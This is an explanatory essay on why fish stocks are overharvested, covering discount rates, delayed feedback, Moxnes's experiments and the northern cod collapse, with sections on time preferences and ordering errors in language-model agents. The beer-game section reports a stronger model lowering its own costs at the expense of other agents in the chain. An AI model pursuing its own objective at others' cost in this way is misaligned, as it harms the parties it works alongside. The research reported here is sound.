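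This is because when α + β equals 1, a stock half the size takes half the effort to fish at the same percentage rate, so the cost per tonne doesn't rise as the stock shrinks. Grafton's team had estimated a sum of exactly 1 for one of its four fisheries. Sinn had objected to an earlier model with this property, arguing that twice as many boats and twice as many fish in the same ocean should more than double the catch because the fish are closer together.

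The dispute is therefore partly about measurement, and the answer can differ between fisheries. Stock-dependent costs often make a large stock more profitable, but depletion can still be profitable where fish gather in dense schools or boats catch a rare species alongside a common one. Where a large stock is more profitable, fishers still have to accept smaller catches while it rebuilds. Ray Hilborn, one of Grafton's co-authors, expected this to work only where individuals or groups hold secure shares of the catch, since otherwise competitors could take the fish they leave.

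### Impatience among fishers

If discounting matters in practice, impatient fishers should take more than patient ones who fish the same waters. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt tested this in a field study of fishers in Brazil, published in 2011. They measured patience with choices between earlier and later rewards, and cooperativeness with a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. They then compared the results with the mesh size of the fishers' nets and the hole size of their shrimp traps, since smaller openings catch young animals that could otherwise grow and breed.

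Fishers who were more impatient or less cooperative used equipment that did more damage to the stock. Patience did not predict how much fishers contributed in the game, where contributions had no effect on later rounds. This supports the idea that impatient fishers do more damage because they give less weight to future harm, and not just because they are more selfish.

The study shows only a correlation. A fisher who needs money this week may choose both the earlier reward and the finer net because of that need, in which case a loan might change both choices. The fishers also shared the resource, so each bore only part of the future loss. An equally impatient sole manager would have a stronger reason to limit the catch.

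### The discount factor in a learning algorithm

In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the degree of impatience directly. The discount factor, γ, is the weight that the algorithm gives to a reward one time step later, so a reward n steps later has a weight of γ^n. With n steps in a year, the equivalent yearly discount rate is

yearly rate = γ^(−n) − 1

A common choice is γ = 0.99, which looks patient. Whether it is depends on the length of a step.

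| Length of a step | Yearly rate when γ = 0.99 | Best model stock, simple rule | γ that gives 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.0% | 487 | 0.952 |
| Month | 12.8% | 348 | 0.9959 |
| Week | 69% | 0 | 0.99906 |
| Day | about 3,800% | 0 | 0.99987 |

The stock sizes depend on how the discount compares with the stock's growth over one step. With γ = 0.99, a reward has to grow by about 1.01% per step to be worth waiting for. The model stock can grow by at most 40% a year, which is 3.3% a month but only 0.77% a week. If steps are weekly and fishing costs don't rise as the stock falls, catching every fish therefore earns the highest discounted reward, and a program that learns the task perfectly will do that.

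Designers often keep γ below 1 because very distant rewards make learning slower or less stable. They may not intend it as a judgement about future catches, but the algorithm still discounts those catches. If they shorten the time step from a year to a day to make a simulation more realistic and leave γ at 0.99, they raise the yearly discount rate from 1% to about 3,800%. A trained fishing policy is therefore hard to interpret unless its designers report both γ and the length of a step.

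### A known final period

A fixed end date can cause depletion even when the manager doesn't discount. Suppose a manager must maximise the total catch from the model stock over ten years. The stock starts at 500 and grows each year before fishing begins. Catching 100 every year gives a total of 1,000 and leaves 500 in the water. Catching 100 for nine years and all 600 in the tenth gives 1,500. The objective assigns no value to fish that remain after the last year, so leaving them would lower the score.

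The depletion can begin earlier if boats can't take everything at once. With a fleet that can land at most 200 a year, the best plan is to fish at or near full capacity for roughly the last four years. An observer who saw only those years might blame impatience or a bad estimate of the stock, even though the manager was following the best plan for the time allowed. A company whose fishing licence is about to expire has the same incentive to deplete the stock.

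An uncertain end date has the same effect as discounting. If fishing has a 5% chance of ending for good after each year, and any fish left at that point are worthless to the manager, a catch next year is worth 95% as much as the same catch now, which is equivalent to γ = 0.95 or a discount rate of 5.3%. The manager then keeps a somewhat smaller stock throughout, but has no known final year in which to take everything. Designers who need a fixed end date can instead give the manager credit for the fish left at the end, though they have to decide what those fish are worth.

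### Measured time preferences of language models

A language-model agent that chooses a catch has no explicit discount factor for its designers to check, so researchers infer time preferences from a model's choices, usually between some money now and more money later.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as the $1,000. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after t years has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). An exponential curve, which marks rewards down by the same percentage every year, fitted poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger ones better. The researchers left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis,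 so the result describes only models with a stable curve.

Mazeika and colleagues note that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future. Such discounting also makes plans unstable. A manager with k = 0.4 a year discounts the coming year at 40% but the year starting ten years from now at only 8%. Under the simple rule, those rates correspond to a stock of zero today and 400 in ten years. The manager would plan to conserve later, but when the tenth year came, the rate for the year ahead would again be 40%.

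Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, ran a similar test on 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The team repeated every question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions. The yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%.

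The team also checked whether those rates were meaningful. On a reliability scale where 1 means that a single interest rate explains every choice, the models scored from 0.75 to 0.98, and newer ones generally scored higher. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Giving the user any of 36 names hardly changed the results of the six models tested.

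If these rates carried over to fishing, the model stock would be safe. Under the simple rule, the best stock would be about 453 at 3.8% and 358 at 11.4%. But 11 of the 16 models had rates above 5%, at which the best size for the whale-like stock is zero. An ordinary financial discount rate is enough to justify liquidating a population that grows this slowly. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates apply in other settings, however, and they regard their scores mainly as a way to compare models.

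Other tests found less orderly choices, especially in small models. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire for people and found that the models discounted three to eight times less steeply than the human comparison group. Even so, the questionnaire measures the discount parameter k per day, and over a full year the models' values imply that they would want roughly 60% to 160% more money for waiting, far above the rates in *EconEvals*. The two studies used different models and questions, so the gap doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent, but it is a reason not to quote a single discount rate for language models in general.

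The same team tested whether models respect a deadline. It offered them $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and specified when the results would count. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose sensibly 95% to 100% of the time. Smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

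Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found another anomaly. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers required less compensation for longer delays, the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected. A discount rate fitted to the smaller model's answers would not be meaningful.

Prompts can also shift these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. An operator could use such a prompt to make a fishing agent more patient, but a prompt that stresses this quarter's revenue might make it less patient.

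### From money to fish

Questions about money give the size and date of each reward, but a fishery manager has to work out what a tonne left in the water will yield, which depends on the size of the stock. A model that always chooses $110 next year over $100 today may still overfish if it doesn't account for how little a small stock grows. It may also answer the money question by recalling typical interest rates, which is reasonable financial advice but weak evidence of how it will act when a large catch is available now.

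Harvests alone don't reveal an agent's discount rate. Suppose an agent repeatedly fishes the model stock down to 250. Under the simple rule, it could be discounting at 20% with perfect knowledge of the stock, or discounting at 5% while believing that the carrying capacity is 571 instead of 1,000 or that the growth rate is 0.1 instead of 0.4. Telling the agent the true growth curve and the current stock would help to separate these explanations. If it then leaves a stock of 437.5, it had been misinformed, but if it still fishes down to 250, it either discounts heavily or cannot use the information.

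## Delayed feedback and excess capacity

A manager with sole rights, a low discount rate and a wish to keep the stock healthy can still deplete it, because the effects of decisions appear years later. This year's catch lowers the stock, which changes its growth in every later year. A boat ordered this year takes time to build and may then fish for decades. The manager sees only current catches and profits, which depend partly on fish that accumulated before most of the boats arrived.

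### A growing fleet on a full stock

Suppose 60 boats begin fishing the model stock at its unfished size of 1,000. Each boat catches 0.1% of the stock a year, so together they catch 60 in the first year. The manager then enlarges the fleet by 20% every year.

| Season | Boats | Stock | Growth | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 124 | 816 | 60 | 102 |
| 8 | 215 | 677 | 87 | 146 |
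| 10 | 310 | 554 | 99 | 171 |
| 12 | 446 | 402 | 96 | 179 |
| 13 | 535 | 319 | 87 | 171 |
| 15 | 770 | 156 | 53 | 120 |

After four years of expansion, the catch passes the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) of 100 while the stock is still above 80% of its carrying capacity. Catches rise for another seven years and peak when the stock is at 402, well below the 500 that produces MSY. Over the first twelve seasons, 46% of the total catch comes from shrinking the stock, and nobody can land that part again without first letting the stock rebuild.

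Profits are just as misleading. If fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and each boat costs $200,000 a year, the fleet's yearly profit peaks at about $110 million in the tenth season, above the $64 million maximum that the fishery can sustain. The average boat still covers its costs in the fourteenth season.

The catch per boat falls from 1,000 tonnes in the first season to 816 in the fifth. But it would fall by 40% even if the stock shrank only to its most profitable size of 600, so the manager can't tell from an early decline whether the fleet is too large. In real fisheries the catch per boat may hardly fall, as happened with northern cod.

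If the manager waits for catches to drop before acting, the fleet will already have 535 boats, when 200 would be enough to take the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Fishing full time, those 535 boats would remove 53% of the stock a year, more than it can replace at any size. If boats take two years to build, another 235 are already on order. If the manager had capped the fleet at 124 boats in the fifth season, the catch would have fallen from 102 to 86 and the stock would have settled at about 689.

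### Moxnes's experiments

The Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people make this mistake when they have no competitors. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage the same simulated fish stock separately, each with exclusive rights to it. The stock started out unfished. Participants consistently bought too many boats, and on average they ended up with 60% overcapacity and a stock 15% below its optimal level.

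The gap between the 60% excess in boats and the 15% shortfall in stock suggests that people limited their fishing once they had overbuilt. In the model fishery, which differs from the one Moxnes used, yearly profit is highest with 160 boats and a stock of 600. A 60% excess would mean 256 boats, which would push the stock down to 360 if they all fished full time. Keeping the stock at 510, 15% below the optimum, takes only about 196 boats, so the other 60 would sit idle. Moxnes points out that the combination of overcapacity and tough quotas resembled Norwegian and other fisheries of the time.

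The exact size of the error is less certain. An unfished stock has extra fish to take at first, so its owner can profitably use more boats early on than the fishery will need later. The measured excess therefore depends on how the researcher calculates the best plan. Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) note in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management* that losses can't be measured exactly in most experiments of this complexity, because nobody can work out the efficient solution beforehand.

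Moxnes also used a task without boats, in which people manage reindeer that feed on lichen in winter. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996), people set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen, and all of them erred towards overexploitation. In a later version, from *Are advice adhered to?* (Moxnes, 2009), each person takes over the land from a previous owner and tries to reach the maximum sustainable yield as soon as possible. Participants learn from the instructions how much a reindeer eats and that lichen grows fastest at an intermediate density. They have no rivals and are given the goal, so neither competition nor a preference for early income easily explains overgrazing.

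Moxnes's explanation is that people use a static mental model, in which each herd size goes with a certain amount of lichen, so a smaller herd should mean more lichen. But the amount of lichen changes each year by its growth minus what the herd eats. If a smaller herd still eats more than grows, the lichen keeps declining, only more slowly.

The same mistake is easy to make with fish. Suppose the model stock has fallen to 200, where it grows by 64 a year, and boats are taking 90. A manager with a static model cuts the catch to 75 and expects the stock to recover. Instead, the stock falls to 189 and its growth falls to 61. The manager then cuts the catch to 65, which is still more than the stock's growth. If the manager had closed the fishery at the start, the stock would have passed 500 in four years and could then have supported a catch of 100 a year.

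If people overgraze because they misunderstand the dynamics, a better explanation should help. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated the reindeer task with an interactive program that let people explore how lichen growth varies. The results suggest that the program reduced misperceptions as early as the first trial, in which people had previously made serious errors.

Moxnes (2023), in *Challenges for sustainability*, blamed overinvestment and depletion on a habit of waiting to see what happens before adjusting. This habit works when effects appear quickly, as when adjusting the temperature of a shower. In the growing fishery above, it means adding boats for seven years after the catch has passed MSY.

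### The same stock with more or less information

Hey and colleagues simplified the problem so that they could calculate the best plan exactly. In their experiment, 121 people in Italy and the Netherlands each managed a resource alone for 100 rounds. The resource followed logistic growth with K = 1,000 and r = 1.5, so it could grow by up to 375 per round. Harvesting cost nothing and there was no discounting. The instructions didn't mention fish, because sympathy for them might have affected people's decisions.

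The best plan is to take 500 in the first round and 375 in every later round until the last, then take everything, for a total of 38,125. Efficiency is the share of that total a person collected. The researchers varied whether people could preview how much the stock would grow after any possible harvest, and whether they saw the exact stock or a number up to 25% too high or too low.

| Information | People | Average efficiency | Efficiency of a simple rule | Mostly overharvested |
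|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth preview, exact stock | 25 | 87% | 100% | 40% |
| Growth preview, noisy stock | 35 | 73% | 99.7% | 51% |
| Exact stock only | 31 | 66% | 98.6% | 35% |
| Noisy stock only | 30 | 40% | 85.4% | 10% |

The simple rules used only the information that people in the same group had. For those who knew the exact stock but not how it grew, the rule was to leave 10% less each round until growth declined, then step back and continue with half-sized steps. This rule came within 10 units of the best stock after nine rounds. Except in the last group, missing information therefore accounts for only a small part of the losses, which came mostly from people making poor use of the information they had.

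The participants failed in different directions, however. Of those given the least information, 90% took too little. About 45% of all participants alternated between harvesting heavily and letting the stock recover, and another 34% tried to hold either the stock or the catch steady. A further 17% took very little throughout. The researchers suggest that this last group may have believed that growth rises in a straight line with the stock, which would make a larger stock always seem better.

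This counts against any claim that misunderstanding a resource always leads to overharvesting. The results probably differ from Moxnes's because the tasks do. Hey and colleagues gave people a full stock, where a cautious person errs by taking too little, while the reindeer managers inherited a depleted one. Hey's participants also had no boats to overbuy. Their stock grew so fast that one round without harvesting could restore it from 233 to 500, whereas the model stock would need four years, so they could see and repair a mistake almost immediately.

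Even so, three people wiped out the resource within 19 rounds. All three could preview growth, but the stock level they saw was noisy. Their last harvest was no larger than the displayed stock but exceeded the actual stock.

### How good years add boats

Real stocks fluctuate, which makes overbuilding harder to reverse. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters described this process as a ratchet in a 1993 article in *Science*. A run of good years encourages companies to invest in more boats and processing plants. When conditions return to normal, the industry has too much capacity and asks the government for help, citing the investments and jobs at stake. The government often responds with subsidies, which keep the extra boats fishing until the next good years bring more.

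In the model fishery, boats break even at a stock of 200. A subsidy of $100,000 a boat would halve the owner's cost and lower the break-even stock to 100, the threshold for collapse. Even without a subsidy, an owner who has already paid for a boat gains by sending it out whenever the catch more than covers fuel and wages. If those come to $100,000 a year, existing boats will also keep fishing until the stock reaches 100, though nobody would buy a new one.

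The ratchet combines misjudgement with political pressure. Investors who treat a run of good years as normal make much the same mistake as Moxnes's participants, but a minister who grants a subsidy may understand the fish stock well and still prefer to avoid layoffs this year. Better forecasts would help the investors but wouldn't remove the pressure on the minister. A limit on the number of boats, set before the good years begin, would address both problems as long as the government kept to it.

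### The Peruvian anchoveta

The Peruvian anchovy, or anchoveta, is a small, fast-growing fish that factories grind into animal feed. Its collapse during the El Niño warming of 1972–73 is the best-known case of a bad year hitting a stock fished by a large fleet. According to FAO catch records, landings rose from almost nothing in the early 1950s to about 13 million tonnes in 1970, then fell to under 5 million in 1972 and under 2 million in 1973.

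El Niño explains the timing of the collapse but is unlikely to be the only cause. Anchoveta had survived El Niños for thousands of years, and landings had recovered quickly after a weaker one in 1965–66. By 1970 the fleet was landing more than the roughly 10 million tonnes a year that Peru's scientific advisers considered sustainable, and it was large enough to catch that amount in a few months. The warm water also crowded the remaining fish into cool pockets near the coast, where boats could catch them easily.

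The El Niño of 1997–98 was at least as strong as that of 1972, and landings again fell below 2 million tonnes. But they exceeded 8 million in 1999 and 11 million in 2000, whereas after 1972 they took until the 1990s to return to such levels. Peru was by then watching the stock more closely and closed the fishery sooner, so the faster recovery suggests that heavy fishing had made the first collapse deeper and longer.

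Changes in the ocean complicate the comparison. Francisco Chavez and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2003 that the Pacific alternates between long periods that favour anchoveta and periods that favour sardines, and that a sardine period began in the mid-1970s. Even a lightly fished anchoveta stock might have recovered slowly during that period. Landings are also only a rough guide to stock size.

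People can blame a bad year for a decline that had already begun. If the model stock doesn't grow in the twelfth season of the growing-fleet example, the next catch drops from 179 to 119, and an observer would naturally blame the weather for the collapse. Yet the stock falls below 100 in the sixteenth season whether or not the bad year occurs. Peru's fleet was no longer growing that fast, so weather surely mattered more there. Most likely, El Niño triggered the collapse and the oversized fleet had left the stock unable to absorb the shock.

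### Orders already placed in the beer game

A manager who buys boats while others are still under construction is ignoring earlier decisions that haven't taken effect yet. Researchers have studied this error for decades with the beer game, a business-school exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next company up the chain. Deliveries take several rounds. Each company pays to store beer and pays a larger penalty for orders it can't fill.

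Good players of the beer game count their supply line, the beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 8 units short and deliveries take four days. One extra order of 8 solves the problem. A player who counts only the stock on hand orders another 8 on each of the four days and ends up with 24 units too many. In a 1989 study, John Sterman estimated that people gave the supply line only 34% of the weight they gave the stock on hand. Underweighting the supply line helps produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause growing swings in orders up the chain.

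Language models can make the same error. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They ran each arrangement 32 times, with 20 rounds per run. The agents gave too little weight to the supply line in every condition, even when they could see the stock and unfilled orders of the whole chain. When all four agents were the same model, the variance of orders increased by 74% to 82% along the chain. A simple formula that subtracted incoming shipments did not show the bias.

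Stronger models did lower costs in that study. A chain run by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, cost 487 on average, compared with 751 for DeepSeek-V3. But putting one stronger model upstream in a chain of weaker ones raised the total cost, because the stronger model reduced its own costs at the expense of the others. The study reports whether the supply-line bias was statistically significant but not how large it was, so it can't show whether the stronger models had less of it.

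Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, measured the bias in four recent models. Each chain ran for 40 simulated days on ten different sequences of customer demand. The agents saw their own supply line every day and were told to minimise the cost of the whole chain. The table shows how much weight each model gave the supply line compared with the stock on hand. It also shows how much more each chain cost, when no typhoon came, than a chain that always reordered up to a fixed target.

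| Decision-maker | Weight on the supply line | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 77% |
| Rule based on Sterman's players | 34% | 116% |

Three of the models therefore counted more of the supply line than Sterman's players, while Sonnet 5.5 counted less. As retailer and as factory, Sonnet ordered more when more stock was already on its way. As importer, it raised its orders by about two units a day when a typhoon closed the port, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. The comparison with people is approximate because Sterman's figure comes from a weekly game with different demand.

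The bias doesn't directly explain the extra costs. Opus counted about as much of the supply line as Sol but had much higher costs, mainly because it held more stock. Swings in orders are also a poor guide to costs. In normal weather, orders varied less than customer demand in all four chains, even Sonnet's.

In *MANGO Arena* (2026), the variance of language models' orders at the retailer was 7 to 25 times that of demand, but much of this came from batching. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of all decisions and then bought in bulk, although the game had no fixed ordering cost to justify this. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 largely overcame human-like biases in a one-period ordering task but still did poorly against the bullwhip effect. Because batching can also raise the variance of orders, experimenters have to measure directly whether an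 agent remembers its earlier orders, as Joo and colleagues did.

Good average results can also hide occasional very bad ones. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with more than 100 students who had played the game at Georgia Tech. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% relative to the students, and the small model Qwen-3 4B cut them by 77%. But over 30 runs under identical conditions, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst. Differences between runs grew over time because early orders changed the stock that later decisions depended on.

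Asking Qwen for 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make the runs more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and tend to overlook orders already on the way or overreact to shortages. A spending limit worked better, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It limits how much a model can over-order during a shortage, roughly as a cap on boats limits how much a fleet can grow after a few good years.

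### From ordering stock to harvesting it

The beer game is more like buying boats than catching fish. In both cases, a manager pays for something that arrives later and must remember what is already on the way. It would be risky to let an agent that ignores its supply line, as Sonnet 5.5 largely did, decide how many boats to build.

Setting a catch differs from ordering beer because a fish stock has to produce its own replacements. A company that runs out of beer can order more, and the factory's ability to brew doesn't depend on how much beer is on the shelf. A company that orders too much can stop until the surplus is sold. A depleted fish stock grows more slowly the smaller it gets, so the same delay in noticing a mistake does more harm, and the harm takes longer to repair. An agent that counted every outstanding order could still cut a catch from 90 to only 75 when the stock was growing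 by 64, and the stock would keep shrinking.

Joo and colleagues also told each agent the size of its supply line, whereas a fishery manager has to infer how much past catches will reduce future growth. Most beer games also involve four decision-makers, so some of the instability comes from each reacting to the others. BioBlue, a set of tests in which a language model harvests a renewable resource by itself, removes that source of instability. A test even closer to Moxnes's fishery would start with an unfished stock, have one agent order boats that take two years to arrive, and count how many it buys before catches begin to fall.

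## Misread stock signals in the northern cod collapse

The managers of northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, had research surveys and, from 1977, legal control over most of the fishing grounds. Their cautious target was to harvest about a fifth of the catchable stock each year. But they allowed fishing at twice that rate or more for over a decade, because they believed the stock was much larger than it was. The fishery closed in 1992 and stayed closed for 32 years.

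### Foreign fleets and the 200-mile zone

In the century before 1950, boats took an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious sign of decline, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a panel appointed by the Canadian government. Most Newfoundland crews fished close to shore in summer, when the cod came in to feed. Few boats could reach the deep offshore waters where the fish gathered to spawn.

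Powerful European trawlers began to fish those gatherings after the middle of the century. Catches peaked in 1968 at 810,000 tonnes, more than three times the historical average, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock shrank through the 1970s, and inshore landings fell to their lowest level on record. This first decline was a commons problem. An international commission set quotas, but Harris describes them as so high that the fleets could not have filled them.

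In 1977 Canada claimed a fishing zone 200 nautical miles wide, which made it almost the sole manager of the fishery. Two edges of the Grand Bank, the Nose and the Tail, remained outside it. In 1986 European Community countries reported landing about 100,000 tonnes from those areas, although the international quota allowed them only about 36,000. Canada's quota for northern cod that year was 266,000 tonnes.

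The federal fisheries department set a catch target of roughly 20% of the exploitable biomass, the fish large enough to catch. As its estimates of the stock rose, it raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984 and kept it there until 1988. Catches improved and the stock grew, so the strategy seemed to be working. Companies reorganised and invested because they expected more fish, and this kind of fleet growth makes later quota cuts harder.

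### The assessments of the 1980s

Taking 20% of a stock requires knowing its size. A standard method, cohort analysis, works backwards from the catch. If boats have caught 60 million of the cod born in a certain year, and scientists estimate that another 40 million died naturally, about 100 million must have been alive at the start. This total is fairly reliable once most of those fish are dead. For cod that are still alive, scientists have to estimate how many remain, and they calibrate the estimate against research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers.

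The stock estimate for the current year, which determines the quota, is the least certain. If it is too high, the error becomes clear only years later, when the expected fish fail to appear in catches.

In late 1988, with two more years of data and better statistical methods, the department's scientists found that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the target. Fishing mortality, F, is the rate at which fishing removes fish. If nothing else killed any fish, fishing would kill 18% of them in a year at F = 0.20 and 36% at F = 0.45, the panel's minimum estimate for northern cod.

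The stock grew until at least 1984 despite this fishing pressure, mostly because unusually large numbers of young fish joined it. The growth was real but poor evidence that the harvest rate was right. Harris wrote that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and had relied too heavily on short, unreliable data series.

Inshore fishers' landings, by contrast, kept falling even as they bought more boats and gear, and at the panel's hearings in 1989 they repeatedly complained that nobody had listened to them. Harris thought their scepticism might have served as a warning if scientists had been less committed to the idea that the strategy was working. Still, poor inshore catches were ambiguous, because changes in the ocean had diverted the cod's migration before, and the fishery had failed in some places for several years in a row without any general decline.

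### Quotas above the advice

After the revision, scientists advised halving the 266,000-tonne quota to about 133,000 tonnes for 1989. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 tonnes and appointed the review panel, chaired by Leslie Harris, president of Memorial University of Newfoundland.

In its final report, in February 1990, the panel confirmed that the stock was declining and called for fishing mortality to be cut immediately from at least 0.45 to 0.30, and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. If the stock size stayed the same, the first step would lower the catch by a little over a quarter and the second would lower it to half its original level. Applied to the 1989 quota, these reductions would give catches of roughly 168,000 and 118,000 tonnes. The government set quotas of about 199,000 tonnes for 1990 and 190,000 for 1991. It planned 185,000 for 1992, but cut this to 120,000 that February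 after a survey found far fewer fish, and closed the fishery in July.

By a rough calculation, the earlier estimation errors account for about three-quarters of the excess quota, and these decisions account for the rest. If half the quota was the right amount throughout 1984–88, the bad estimates allowed about 133,000 excess tonnes a year, or 665,000 over five years. If 133,000 tonnes remained the right limit after that, the excess was 102,000 tonnes in 1989, 66,000 in 1990 and 57,000 in 1991, a total of 225,000.

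The later excess catch probably did more harm per tonne, because it came from a smaller stock. It was also easier to avoid, since ministers already had the warning. But following the advice might not have been enough. In 1990, two years before the fishery closed, even the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

Forward (2026) reports in *In cod we trust* that the moratorium eliminated around 30,000 jobs almost overnight, the largest layoff in Canadian history. People had expected the fish to return within a few years. Instead, some communities emptied, and a Port Union plant that had employed about 1,000 people later reopened to process shrimp with 200 workers.

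### Hyperstability

Many accounts of the collapse blame the catch rates of offshore trawlers. Catch per unit effort (CPUE), for instance the tonnes landed per hour of trawling, would rise and fall in proportion to the stock if boats fished at random. But skippers look for dense groups of fish, and may still find them when few groups are left. A more general relationship is

CPUE = q N^b

Here N is the size of the stock, q is a constant and b describes how strongly catch rates respond to abundance. When b = 1, CPUE is proportional to the stock. When b is below 1, CPUE falls more slowly than the stock, which is called hyperstability.

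Suppose b = 0.3 and the stock has fallen to 20% of its original size. CPUE is then 0.2^0.3 = 0.62, or 62% of its original level. A manager who assumes that CPUE is proportional to stock size believes that 62% of the fish remain. If the manager means to take 20% of them, the quota is 12.4% of the original stock. Since only 20% is left, the boats take 62% of the remaining fish.

| Stock remaining | CPUE remaining | Share actually taken when the manager aims for 20% |
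|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 81% | 32% |
| 20% | 62% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |

The error grows as the stock shrinks, so even a sensible target can lead to collapse. If the manager of the model stock actually took 20% a year, the stock would settle at 500 and yield 100. If the manager aims for 20% but b = 0.3, a stock that starts at 1,000 keeps falling, to 513 by the fifth year and 105 by the twelfth. That year, CPUE is at 51% of its starting level and the quota is 102. Both are almost exactly what the manager would expect from a healthy stock of 500, but the next year's quota is larger than the whole stock.

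In 1999, George Rose and David Kulka reported an even more misleading pattern in northern cod. As the stock declined, the remaining cod packed into a small area where trawlers could catch them easily, so catch rates rose. Fitting the formula to this pattern would require a negative b.

Better equipment can also hide a decline in the stock. Harris suspected that the assessments had underestimated how much new technology helped trawlers, particularly when they fished spawning groups. If gear becomes 5% more effective each year, the stock can shrink by 39% over ten years while catch rates stay level.

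### Three lessons and a challenge

In 1996, Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire drew several lessons from the collapse. One was that assessment errors can cause overfishing, either because optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats or because optimistic estimates of the current stock lead to excessive quotas. Another was that using commercial catch rates to estimate the stock carries a major risk of overestimating it, so governments need to keep paying for independent surveys.

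Finally, Walters and Maguire warned that fishing can leave too few adults to replace the stock, even in a species as fertile as cod. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, which had encouraged the belief that a few spawners would be enough. They concluded that harvest targets should be lower than often assumed, especially where estimates are uncertain. They also suggested closing large areas to fishing, which would limit the share of the stock that boats can reach and would not require an accurate count.

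Peter Shelton tested the second lesson in a 2005 paper, *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. He tried several relationships between catch rates and stock size, then re-estimated the historical stock using only research surveys. The commercial data had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

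This doesn't contradict Rose and Kulka. Catch rates can be badly misleading yet have little influence on the quota if scientists also use other data. The surveys had problems too, because the series was short and scientists could not fully correct for changes in survey dates or ocean conditions. So there is good evidence that hyperstability occurred in northern cod, but weaker evidence that it explains the main errors in the assessments. A manager who had ignored commercial catch rates might still have set the quota too high.

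### Cold water, discarding and natural deaths

Another possibility is that most of the cod died of something other than reported fishing. The sea off Newfoundland was extremely cold in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and older rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At a rate of 2.5, 92% of the fish would die within a year even without fishing.

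If that estimate is right, natural deaths alone could have caused a collapse, even under a perfect harvest policy. It would also mean that cod kept dying in large numbers after the moratorium began.

However, scientists cannot observe most natural deaths, so they infer them from fish that disappear without showing up in the catch records. If a crew throws dead young cod overboard and doesn't report them, those fish can look like natural deaths. The department's current model allows for some unreported catch but can only estimate how much there was. Harris listed misreported catches and discards among the weaknesses in the original data, and wanted the fishery to stop killing cod aged two to five. In a 1994 analysis, Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers rejected the environmental explanation and blamed overfishing.

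The order of events also makes it hard to blame nature alone. Fishing mortality was at least double its target from 1977, and the panel found that the stock was already declining before the capelin collapsed. The department estimates that surplus growth stayed positive until the collapse and then dropped sharply between 1991 and 1995. Most plausibly, heavy fishing reduced the stock first, and then poor conditions, unreported catches or both made the decline much steeper. The available data don't reliably show how much each contributed.

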